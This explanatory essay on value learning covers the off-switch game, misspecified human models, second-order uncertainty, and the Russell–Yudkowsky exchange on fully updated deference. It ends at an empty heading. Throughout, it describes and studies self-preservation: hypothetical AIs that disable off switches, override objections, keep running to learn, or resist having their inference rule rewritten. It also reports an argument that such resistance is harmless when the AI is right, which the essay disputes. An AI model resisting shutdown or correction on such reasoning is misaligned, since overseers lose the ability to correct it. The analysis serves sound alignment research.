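# Second-order uncertainty in value learning: a learner's doubt about its own inference procedure

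## How a value learner infers values, and why it defers

A value learner is an AI system that acts on values it infers from what people do, say and approve of. Designers of a conventional system write its goal in advance, and written goals tend to leave things out. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. A value learner starts out unsure what people want, and that uncertainty can give it a reason to let them stop it. Researchers disagree about how strong this reason remains when the learner's method of inferring values is faulty.

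### From behaviour to values

The standard formal treatment is Bayesian. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a machine that begins with a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate set of human values before any evidence comes in, and revises those probabilities as it watches people act. The candidates that receive any probability at all make up the learner's hypothesis space. To revise them the learner needs a human model: an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on their values, including how often and in what ways they err. The human model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with given values would have acted as this person did. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior:

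P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values)

A learner can infer people's values from their behaviour only if it has a model of how those values affect what they do, and a bad model can lead it to infer the opposite of what they value. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a move that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumes perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

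A common way to allow for error is the noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × value), so that

P(choice | values) = exp(β × value of that choice) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

The higher the rationality parameter β, the more reliably a person chooses the option they value more. Suppose someone is choosing between two ice creams and values their favourite by 1 unit more. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. They pick the favourite 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 percent at β = 3, and mistakes disappear as β grows without limit. Mistakes are also rarer when the difference in value is larger. β also sets how much weight the learner gives to anything the person does. If the learner is deciding between "prefers vanilla by 1" and "prefers chocolate by 1", each observed choice multiplies the odds in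 favour of the chosen flavour by exp(β), which is about 20 at β = 3.

### The off-switch game

Deference means letting a human instruction, such as an order to stop, override the learner's own best estimate of what to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question of when a machine should defer as a two-player game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human acts on the true U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed (U) or switches it off (0). The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, so the two players differ only in what they know.

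*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives a numerical example of the game. Robbie, a robot assistant, is considering whether to book its owner Harriet into an expensive hotel. Its belief about the hotel's net value to her is uniform from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth the average, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, there is a 40 percent chance that the value is negative and Harriet says no, which yields 0, and a 60 percent chance that she says yes, which yields 30 on average. Asking is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking outright, because Harriet's veto removes a 40 percent chance of a hotel whose value to her would average −20.

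Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the plan being good and to its being bad. This result is closely related to the theorem that free information never lowers expected value. High confidence makes the advantage of waiting smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In a variant from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), the robot's belief about the hotel's value runs from −10 to 90, so it is 90 percent sure that the hotel is a good idea. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5.

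This reasoning assumes that Harriet's answer depends on the hotel's value. Suppose Robbie instead believes she vetoes at random 40 percent of the time, whatever the hotel is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Robbie expects from booking immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that a robot never gains by waiting if it models the human as a random part of the environment.

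### When the human makes mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between the perfect Harriet and the lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a very good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not.

They worked out the trade-off for a noisy human who approves a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

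Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the plan's value. The second is the value that would be lost if the overrides were random. A robot with a small σ, an estimated value far from zero, and a human with a low β will act on its best guess without asking.

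Bell curves and this particular kind of noise are convenient assumptions, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, did without them. Their analysis covers any belief and any pattern of error. It implies that acting beats asking exactly when

P(plan good) × P(human errs, if good) × average gain > P(plan bad) × P(human is right, if bad) × average loss

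The left side is the value lost to mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the harm that sound vetoes prevent. In the hotel example, suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether or not the hotel suits her. When Robbie's belief runs from −40 to 60, asking is the better choice until her error rate passes about 31 percent. When it runs from −10 to 90, Neth finds that asking is the worse choice once her error rate passes about 1.2 percent. Harriet is equally reliable in both cases, but Robbie is more confident in the second. For any error rate above zero, a robot could be confident enough to ignore her.

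Neth thinks this undercuts the main appeal of value learning. It appealed to designers because they could not write down the right reward function, and a robot that always deferred would have spared them the need. If deference depends on the robot's prior, they have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth seems right that deference is not guaranteed. Neth also argues that misleading signals about preferences are common, but does not estimate how often a robot with a sensible prior would refuse to ask.

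In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a robot that learns a human's utility function from stated preferences she sends it, then decides what to do. They proved that if the human can err and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility, deferring is never optimal, whether or not the robot is right. They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, while robots that approximated the whole posterior made choices close to those given by a more exact calculation.

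Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated robots that were very unsure of themselves, and found that a robot delivers the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Doubt beyond that level makes the robot defer more but makes it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose among.

Even a perfectly rational human would not guarantee that the machine defers, because the original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that an AI assisting a perfectly rational person can still sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

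### Confident error

In the hotel cases Robbie had the right idea of how often Harriet errs. The trouble is worse when the human model is wrong.

For example, a learner that serves you ice cream might start with even odds on whether you prefer vanilla or chocolate, and assume β = 3. Each day for ten days, it watches you take a scoop of vanilla from the office freezer. It assumes the freezer holds both flavours, but there is only vanilla. Each scoop multiplies the odds for vanilla by 20, so after ten scoops they are about ten trillion to one. Then you ask for chocolate, which cuts the odds by a factor of 20, to about 500 billion to one. The learner's best explanation is that you made a mistake, which happens about one time in twenty under its human model, so it serves you vanilla. By the rule from Wängberg and colleagues, it has no reason to check with you tomorrow.

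A more sophisticated human model can make this worse. Suppose the learner also assumes that people who love vanilla are embarrassed by their plain taste and ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do. Your request for chocolate is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so neither it nor a thousand more like it would change the odds. Disagreement is informative only if it is more probable when the learner is wrong than when it is right, and the human model determines both probabilities.

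The freezer is an example of choice set misspecification, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A robot learning from people treats a choice as roughly the best of some set of options, but it can be wrong about which options the person had. The off-switch game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which errors that a programmer might introduce into the robot's reward function remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A later analysis, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, varied three other assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that feedback costs nothing. Minor changes to these were enough to produce agents that lack corrigibility, the property of accepting shutdown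 and correction without resisting or evading them.

### What can be wrong with the procedure

A learner's inference procedure can go wrong in its hypothesis space, its model of the human or its updating rule, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A value learner's hypothesis space is misspecified when none of the hypotheses in it is true. In Russell's paperclip example, a robot is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but her true value is 12 cents. More evidence makes the robot increasingly sure of 25 cents, the nearest value it allows. In Russell's more serious example, a robot learns Harriet's environmental priorities from a long list that omits the colour of the sky. The robot will turn the sky orange if doing so slightly improves the results for sea level and rainfall.

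The ice cream learner had no such gap among its candidate values. "Prefers chocolate" was in its hypothesis space from the start, but its human model kept the evidence from ever supporting it. A contributor to the online discussion *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes a worse failure of the same kind, in which a learner that understands the world well but assumes people are Boltzmann-rational gives someone heroin to find out whether they like it, then concludes that they love it and should have a great deal more. Errors in the human model are also the hardest to rule out. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use, including the noisy-choice model.

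Exact Bayesian updating is intractable for large problems, so a real system will approximate it, and different approximations discard different information. In simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, the robots received the same kind of data from the same kind of human, but the one that discarded its uncertainty as it updated was the only one that never deferred.

Robbie's doubt about the hotel is first-order uncertainty. It is doubt about which values in the hypothesis space are Harriet's, and it takes the inference procedure for granted. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about whether that procedure is right. After ten days, the ice cream learner has almost no first-order uncertainty left, and it never had any second-order uncertainty. Evidence tends to remove first-order uncertainty even when the learner's conclusion is false. Once a learner has absorbed all the evidence it can get, first-order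 uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer. This problem is known as fully updated deference.

The learner could assign some probability to its human model being wrong. A request for chocolate could then be evidence against the model, whereas before the learner could only treat it as a slip. But the learner would need a further procedure to weigh that possibility, with its own assumptions about what people say when a model of them is wrong. Does doubt about the first procedure keep the learner deferring, or does the learner just make its confident mistake in the second procedure instead?

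## The view that a wider prior keeps human correction informative

People who want to build doubt into the learner start from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. No evidence can therefore raise a prior of zero, though enough of it can raise a prior of one in a million. For this reason, statisticians reserve zero for what is logically impossible. This policy is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

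The ice cream example shows that a little doubt may be enough to keep correction informative. Suppose the learner had started with a 1 percent chance that the freezer held only vanilla, in which case ten scoops of vanilla would be no evidence of your taste. After ten days, it would still see a 1.6 percent chance that you prefer chocolate, compared with about one in ten trillion for the original learner. Your first request for chocolate would raise the 1.6 percent to 24 percent, and your second would raise it to 87 percent. The original learner would need ten requests to get back to even odds.

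Russell traces the same fault in the paperclip case, where Robbie rules out any value below 25 cents for a paperclip. A paperclip and a staple together are worth a dollar to Harriet, with the paperclip worth 12 cents and the staple 88. Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she rightly refuses, since she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. But even at the lowest value Robbie allows, she would be getting a dollar's worth of paperclips for a 75-cent staple, so Robbie has to treat the refusal as a mistake. A mistake that costs her 25 cents is more probable than one that costs 50, which is what refusing would cost if a paperclip were worth 30 cents. Each refusal therefore makes Robbie more confident that a paperclip is worth 25 cents to her. Russell's advice about ruling out preferences in advance is "don't do it!" If Robbie's prior reached down to zero, the same refusals would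 push its estimate below 20 cents, the value at which the trade is even.

### One objection, with and without doubt

A single decision with high stakes shows what the doubt does to deference. A learner is considering an act that is worth +10 to people if it is good and −50 if it is bad. Under its model, M, the act is 99 percent likely to be good, and people object to 30 percent of good acts and 90 percent of bad ones. Someone objects. The learner calculates

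P(good | objection) = (0.99 × 0.3) / (0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.9706

expected value = 0.9706 × 10 − 0.0294 × 50 ≈ +8.2

Before the objection the expected value was 9.4. The objection has barely moved it, and the learner goes ahead.

Now give the learner a rival hypothesis, W, with a probability of 0.3. Under W the learner has misjudged both the act and the people. The act is 50 percent likely to be bad, and people object to 95 percent of bad acts and only 5 percent of good ones. Objections are more common under W (50 percent of the time) than under M (30.6 percent), so an objection raises W's probability:

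P(W | objection) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.306) ≈ 0.412

If W is true, an act that draws an objection is 95 percent likely to be bad, which makes it worth −47. Averaging over the two models gives

expected value = 0.588 × 8.2 + 0.412 × (−47) ≈ −14.5

so the learner stops. If nobody had objected, the expected value would have been +9.2 and it would have gone ahead. The doubt has not paralysed it, and what the person says now decides what it does.

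The doubt also gives the learner a reason to ask. With M alone, acting at once is worth more than waiting for the person's verdict (9.4 versus 6.9). With W included, waiting is worth more (5.9 versus 0.6).

This kind of doubt protects the learner from a large loss at the risk of a smaller one. If M is right, a learner that accepts every veto loses 2.5 per act on average, because people sometimes block good acts. If W is right, accepting vetoes avoids a loss of 23.5. Because that loss is so much larger, W needs a prior of only about 10 percent for the objection to stop the learner.

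### Surplus features and missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, gave an early formal account of how the size of a robot's hypothesis space affects its obedience. In each round, a human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. An action's value is a weighted sum of its ten features, such as speed or noise. The human knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from the orders, and it then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

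The simulated human chooses noisily. Milli and colleagues set their noise parameter, which is the inverse of β, to 2, so β = 0.5. At that level, the human picks the better of two actions 62 percent of the time when they differ by 1 unit.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, in expectation, as one that follows every order. The estimating robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, its obedience falls to the proportion of orders that are optimal. This is because a robot that knows the weights always takes the best action, so it follows the optimal orders and refuses the mistaken ones.

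That holds for a robot with the right list of features, but Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always followed orders.

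A lemma in the paper helps explain the difference. A robot of this type can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. If it models only one feature, at most two of the ten actions qualify: the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least. An order to take any of the other eight looks like a mistake, whatever the human values. With ten independent features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so the robot can always find weights that make the order correct. Extra features also give the robot more weights to estimate, so its confidence grows more slowly.

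The robots in these feature experiments used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable and ignoring any prior. Milli and colleagues proved that if any robot of the general type would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot does too. They also proved that a wrong belief about β doesn't change what this robot does, because the error rescales every weight by the same factor and so preserves the ranking of actions. Neither guarantee holds for the robot that would be optimal if its model were correct. Its prior can lead it to refuse an order that a hypothesis in its space would explain, because the hypothesis also needs enough probability to affect the decision in time.

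Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of extra features. Their results are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence for giving a robot general-purpose doubt. The extra features were added to a list that was already complete, and the simulated human actually followed the noisy-choice rule. The extra obedience was also temporary, because a robot with extra features still converges on the right weights. For robots whose list is incomplete, Milli and colleagues devised a separate test based on the human's first few orders.

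### Asking how often such a learner is wrong

W had to be written out in advance, with its own numbers. A learner might instead consult its own error rate. People do this when they notice that projects they expect to finish in a week usually take longer, and so allow extra time even though a week still seems right. One proposal treats corrigibility as an "outside view" and would have an AI system reason the same way about overriding people.

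The learner generates many imaginary people, each with known values and a known degree of rationality, and simulates using its own algorithm to infer what each one wants. It then picks out the runs in which the algorithm decides to override an objection or disable its off switch. Since the learner chose their values, it can count how often that decision was right. If the decision was usually wrong, the learner should distrust the same conclusion about a real person, even when its ordinary calculation gives it a 99 percent probability.

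In the example with stakes of +10 and −50, overriding an objection has positive expected value only if the act is good more than five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. Under M alone, 97 percent of the acts that draw an objection are good. If 70 percent of the imaginary cases fit M and 30 percent fit W, the figure falls to 59 percent, so the learner should defer.

This is the same calculation that gave −14.5, done by counting cases. The mixture of imaginary people serves as the prior, and a learner that imagined only people who fit M would count 97 percent and override. So the outside view still requires choosing a prior, but it can also check the updating rule, because the simulation runs the learner's actual algorithm, shortcuts included, against people whose values are known. For a robot that keeps only one best estimate, like some of those that Benavoli and colleagues built, the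 simulation could show how often that estimate is wrong.

The proposal is attractive because the learner would overrule people only where it actually knows better. It might also avoid the problem of fully updated deference, since a learner could exhaust the evidence about one person and still have reason to think that algorithms like its own go wrong in such situations. But the design is far from complete. Someone has to decide which simulated situations are similar enough to the present one to count. The simulated people also need realistic combinations of values and errors, and observed behaviour fits many combinations.

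### If the learner ends up right

A learner that stops deferring may be harmless. Russell asks whether Robbie, a robot, will eventually stop deferring to Harriet, the human it serves, as it learns more about her, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is the benign case. If Robbie's prior gives some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences, Robbie becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain. In the end, according to Russell, it does just what she would have done in its place, and she never has reason to switch it off. The second yes is the paperclip case, in which Robbie becomes certain of something false.

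Some defenders of value learning have turned this into a reply to the problem of fully updated deference. The usual illustration is a powerful AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is right. Under each one, it expects to achieve more by staying on and learning than people would achieve after shutting it down, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to accept shutdown. None of the three is the true human utility function, and the defenders ask what would happen if one were.

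The AI then resists because it believes that shutdown would leave people worse off by their own standards. Resisting does them no harm if the belief is correct, and if it is incorrect, the AI has made an ordinary mistake of the kind that more capable systems make less often. On this account, the illustration is persuasive because it assumes a misspecified prior, which everyone already agrees is dangerous. The defenders do concede that competition may favour systems that act effectively over systems that keep their beliefs accurate.

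The argument works if its premise is granted, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems. Russell's claim that Harriet will never want to switch Robbie off holds only if Harriet makes no mistakes. In the more realistic case where she does, Milli and colleagues' theorem shows that a robot that has learned her values refuses her orders whenever they are wrong. Harriet can't distinguish that robot from one that refuses because it is confidently mistaken, and she can't stop either of them to find out. The claim that capable systems make fewer mistakes is also most plausible for mistakes about the world. The ice cream learner's mistake was about how behaviour reflects values, and a more capable learner with the same model of humans would repeat it.

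Russell defended the premise in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He describes an AI that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as long as it could still learn more. He says an AI that is absolutely certain and absolutely wrong "should never happen", because someone would have had to assign zero probability to every other possibility. Russell adds that the prior doesn't have to contain the exact truth. If it contains a utility function close enough that maximising it gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they are probably still much better off than they would be by their own efforts.

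The exchange also bears on Neth's complaint that getting the prior right is presumably as hard as writing down the reward function. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer, even though someone still has to get the algorithm right. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denies that anyone knows such a rule. He expects the AI's final estimate to be far from human values under any rule that people can currently state. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* says the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

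### What the extra hypotheses must contain

Russell's 99.9 percent reply works only if the hypothesis in the prior that is nearest the truth also has nearly the same consequences. A hypothesis can be right about most of what people care about and still lead to a very different outcome. The robot that turns the sky orange, for example, could have left out only one of Harriet's environmental concerns and been right about all the others. Russell states the guarantee that such a robot has non-negative value to people only under assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior, meaning which hypotheses get any probability and which ones the prior favors.

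Russell wants a prior that allows for an unbounded number of unknown attributes, so that it covers omissions like the sky. When Harriet's decisions make no sense in terms of the attributes Robbie knows about, Robbie can infer that another attribute is involved and try to find out what it is. In 2019 Russell knew of no working examples. In theory, an even wider prior could cover every computer program that might compute a utility function. But a program that scores outcomes doesn't predict what a person with those values will do or say, so the learner still needs a model of human behavior to update on an objection.

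Widening the prior achieves little if the added probability goes to the wrong rivals, as variations on W show. Each row below gives a different rival a probability of 0.3 and leaves M unchanged.

| Rival to M | Expected value after an objection | Expected value after no objection |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.2 | +9.9 |
| W: act 50% bad; people object to 95% of bad acts, 5% of good | −14.5 | +9.2 |
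| Objections as in W, but act only 1% bad | +7.6 | +9.9 |
| Act 50% bad, but people object to 5% of bad acts, 95% of good | +7.7 | −3.5 |

In the third row, the learner doubts its model of people but not its opinion of the act, and it overrides the objection. It would go ahead even if it were certain of the rival model, because the act would still have an expected value of about +0.3. In the last row, it doubts its opinion of the act but treats objections as evidence in the act's favor, so an objection reassures it and silence makes it stop.

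W produces deference because it assumes that people's objections closely track real errors, as Harriet's vetoes did in the hotel example. A catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the learner's specific models is correct, doesn't specify how often people object to good acts or to bad ones. Someone has to add those rates, and the ones in W were chosen to make people reliable.

People can also be unable to correct a learner in time even when its prior gives the truth substantial probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analysed a robot and a human who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point the human can put a block at the side or on top. The human wants the first shape, which needs the block at the side, while the second shape allows either position. The robot assumes that the human chooses perfectly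 but acts as if working alone. It therefore expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the human wants the first shape and 1/2 if they want the second, so seeing one there doubles the odds on the first. A robot that initially gave the first shape a 25 percent probability moves to 40 percent and still builds the second. If the human puts the block on top, the robot takes this as proof that they want the second shape. When the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the second shape, the human cannot stop it from building that shape.

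Lazarski and Fernández Fisac made correction informative again by changing the robot's model of the human, without changing the prior. Their robot assumes that the human has considered how a simpler robot would react and chosen a move to guide it. Under this assumption, someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, where it couldn't be misread, so a block at the side clearly indicates the first. For the class of tasks they study, this lets the human convey either goal whatever the robot's initial belief. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot is more sensitive to wrong assumptions, particularly about whether people are trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that assuming people are teaching makes the robot more responsive to what they do, whether or not the assumption is accurate.

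## The view that the doubt only moves confident error up one level

Yudkowsky accepts that doubt can make an AI defer for a while, but he thinks resolving the doubt would serve the AI better than deferring. He makes this argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, and extends it to doubt about the AI's inference procedure.

### Learning first, then acting

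In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is unsure which of three utility functions is right and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome scores well on all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right, at least in the sense that their actions would score fairly well on it. When it starts to act on the first function, its programmers head for the off switch. The AI concludes that the first function is wrong and gives the other two even odds.

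Suppose the AI can score 100 on either of these functions, but only by scoring 0 on the other. If people shut it down, they would score 60 on the right one. Picking one at random has an expected score of 50, and so does dividing its effort between them. Shutting down gives 60, so the AI shuts down. More doubt strengthens the case for shutting down, because a guess among a hundred possible functions would have an expected score of 1.

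So far this is the defenders' argument. But the AI could also stay on, study people until it knows which function is right, and then act on that one. If studying always works, this option is worth 100 minus the value lost by studying. If that loss is small, the option beats shutting down whenever the AI expects to end up right more than 60 percent of the time, whether there are two functions or a hundred.

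Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their conclusion. The human in their game is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it can and then decide. In the hotel example, asking a Harriet who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 15.4. If Robbie could work out the hotel's exact value to her from her old travel diaries, it would book only when that value was positive, which is worth 18, and letting her veto the booking could only lower that figure.

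The AI has a reason to resist shutdown before it finishes learning if it expects to know more later and to use that knowledge better than people would. It only needs to expect that settling on a utility function will lead to better results. It doesn't need to predict which one it will settle on. A Bayesian can't predict which way its beliefs will move, since it would have moved them already. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would resist from the start, just as an AI with a fixed goal would. A capable human could make the same forecast, and perhaps a weaker reasoner could too, so the AI's intelligence needn't be extreme.

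Russell replied, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, that staying on to watch people is itself an action they might dislike, since it could use up scarce resources or block a railway line. He said an AI that isn't sure people would allow this should announce its plan and wait, as in the off-switch game. If the watching is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem with it.

Russell's reply works for an AI that can still learn from people's answer. The AI in Yudkowsky's example has already seen the programmers head for the switch. It knows they object, but it stays on because it expects a better score that way under every function it still considers possible. For the reply to succeed here, the AI must give some weight to a function under which overriding people scores worse than deferring to them.

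Scott Alexander, the blogger who published the exchange, summarises Yudkowsky's argument with a story. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but doesn't know what it is. People trying to shut the AI down point out that if it goes ahead now, it will never be sure it chose the right colour. It asks them for the colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI really was uncertain about the colour and learned from the answer, but it had no doubt that it should make paperclips.

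Alexander admits that this may feel like cheating, because the AI's values are so badly wrong, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to an AI whose values are off by 1 percent or 0.1 percent. That seems too strong, since Arbital itself lists cases in which a small divergence needn't lead to conflict. The AI may expect its preferred outcome to satisfy people well enough that they don't fight it, or it may stand to lose more in a fight than the difference is worth.

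The argument also doesn't rule out value learning. It shows that doubt about values doesn't keep an AI correctable once the AI has learned what it can from the evidence, so someone still has to write a procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many people want corrigibility because they expect to fail at that, and for them the argument removes what looked like a way around the problem. Someone who thinks that point is far away can accept this and still value the doubt as a stopgap. Cognitive science might improve the model of humans as fast as AI systems outgrow it, and an AI doesn't need a subtle theory of human values to learn that people don't want to die. The weakness of this position is that an AI can foresee that distant point and act on it today.

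### Doubt that no evidence can settle

If learning ends an AI's deference, a designer might try to give the AI doubt that it can't resolve. Arbital argues that this wouldn't work, because the AI has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's behaviour depends on which values are right. In that case, it can work out the values from the behaviour, and then it no longer needs to defer. If it instead believes that behaviour carries no information about values, then an order to stop carries none either, and the AI never had a reason to obey it.

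A designer could aim for something in between, where people's behaviour fits several of the remaining possibilities. But if people can do things that score well on all of them, the AI can probably do things that score even better. For example, if the only possibilities are paperclips and staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score better than anything people would plausibly do.

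Some doubt may remain when the AI has all the evidence it can get. The AI then chooses whatever maximises the average

U = P(U₁) × U₁ + P(U₂) × U₂ + …

Since the probabilities no longer change, this average is a fixed goal like any other. An AI that permanently assigns 70 percent probability to paperclips being the right goal and 30 percent to staples behaves exactly like one that is certain a paperclip is worth 0.7 and a staple 0.3. Yudkowsky made a related point to Russell, that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further evidence worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain of anything.

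The dilemma holds only if the AI can learn people's values in advance and apply them to every later choice. When Harriet vetoes a hotel, Robbie learns only about that hotel. If her reaction to the next one depends on things Robbie couldn't have worked out from her earlier reactions, Robbie has a reason to ask again. How long Robbie keeps having such a reason depends on how well it can predict her objections. An AI much more capable than Harriet, which is the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, might predict nearly all of them.

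### The same problem one level up

A learner with second-order uncertainty has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for ranking them given the evidence. Arbital calls this rule a meta-utility function. Yudkowsky argues that if people noticed the rule was wrong and tried to replace it, the learner would resist for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would resist a change of goal.

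The second ice cream learner shows why. It assumes that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate out of embarrassment, so it learns nothing from requests for chocolate. If you offered to rewrite that assumption, the learner could predict that the new version would take your requests seriously and serve you chocolate. Under its current rule, it would conclude that you almost certainly love vanilla and that the rewrite would leave you worse off. Because it is designed to serve your interests, it would have a reason to resist the change. If it also had a rule for choosing between rules, it would have a reason to resist changes to that rule too.

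*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints material from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post restates the worry that an AI could work out where its learning would eventually lead, adopt that result at once, and ignore "the frantically waving humans" who say that the learning process contains a mistake. Yudkowsky told Russell that a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop. But if the programmers left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it later.

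This claim about the learner's incentives depends on the learner judging the rewrite by its present rule alone. If it gave real weight to the possibility that its rule was wrong, it could treat your offer to rewrite the rule as evidence of that, just as it treated an objection as evidence for W. The doubt would have to last long enough to affect how the learner responds to the offer.

### How routine evidence wears the doubt away

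In the example with stakes of +10 and −50, the learner stopped when someone objected because it gave W a probability of 0.3. Suppose that before anyone objects, it watches people do ordinary things, such as choosing lunch or driving to work. M is a detailed model, and it gave each thing they did a probability of 0.8. W holds that the learner misunderstands people, so its predictions are vaguer, and it gave each one 0.5. None of these observations bears on whether the act is good. Each one still multiplies the odds on W by 0.5/0.8, so after n observations

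odds on W = (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.625ⁿ

| Routine observations | Probability of W before the objection | Expected value of the act after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −14.5 |
| 1 | 21% | −8.6 |
| 2 | 14% | −3.6 |
| 3 | 9.5% | +0.2 |
| 10 | 0.4% | +7.9 |

An objection still stops the learner after two observations, but after three the learner goes ahead despite it. Starting with more doubt doesn't delay this much. For an objection to stop it after ten observations, the learner would need to start with a 92 percent probability on W, and after twenty, 99.9 percent.

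The learner has found out only that M is good at predicting things like lunch. It has no new evidence about whether people's objections track real mistakes. W loses probability anyway, because it combines a claim about objections with vague predictions about everything else. A designer could avoid this with a rival that copies M's predictions about everyday behaviour and differs only on the act and on objections. Routine evidence would leave that rival's probability at 0.3 indefinitely. A catch-all hypothesis can't keep its probability this way, because it doesn't specify which part of M is wrong.

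New objections can also raise the odds on W again. Each objection to a separate act multiplies them by 1.63, which roughly cancels one routine observation. In the discussion under his *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen says that an AI that accepts correction only by updating its beliefs stops being correctable after some number of updates, whereas corrigibility is meant to keep it correctable despite its designers' mistakes. A commenter replies that a Bayesian never stops being correctable. The commenter argues that people who have seen the sun rise countless times would still change their minds after a few failed sunrises. Likewise, an AI that meets about 30 bits of contrary evidence should start looking for hypotheses it hadn't considered, since the alternative is to believe in a one-in-a-billion coincidence.

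Under M, people object to 30.6 percent of acts, so it would take eighteen objections in a row to be that improbable. By then the learner could have overridden the first seventeen. It would be slower still if it only shifted probability between M and W, because after a hundred routine observations people would have to object more than ninety times in a row.

The commenter also thinks that permanent deference is impossible for a rational agent, because the agent would have to let people change their minds forever without ever concluding that they were confused or dishonest. The commenter expects a good enough reasoner to eventually understand human values at least as well as people could teach it by correcting it, and to stop deferring to people only if they make unreasonable demands.

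The commenter is right that nobody should want an AI to obey a random number generator indefinitely. But a learner has to use its model of the human to decide which demands are unreasonable. The learner that expected vanilla lovers to ask for chocolate could receive a thousand requests for chocolate without its model rating any of them as unlikely.

### An error the doubt doesn't cover

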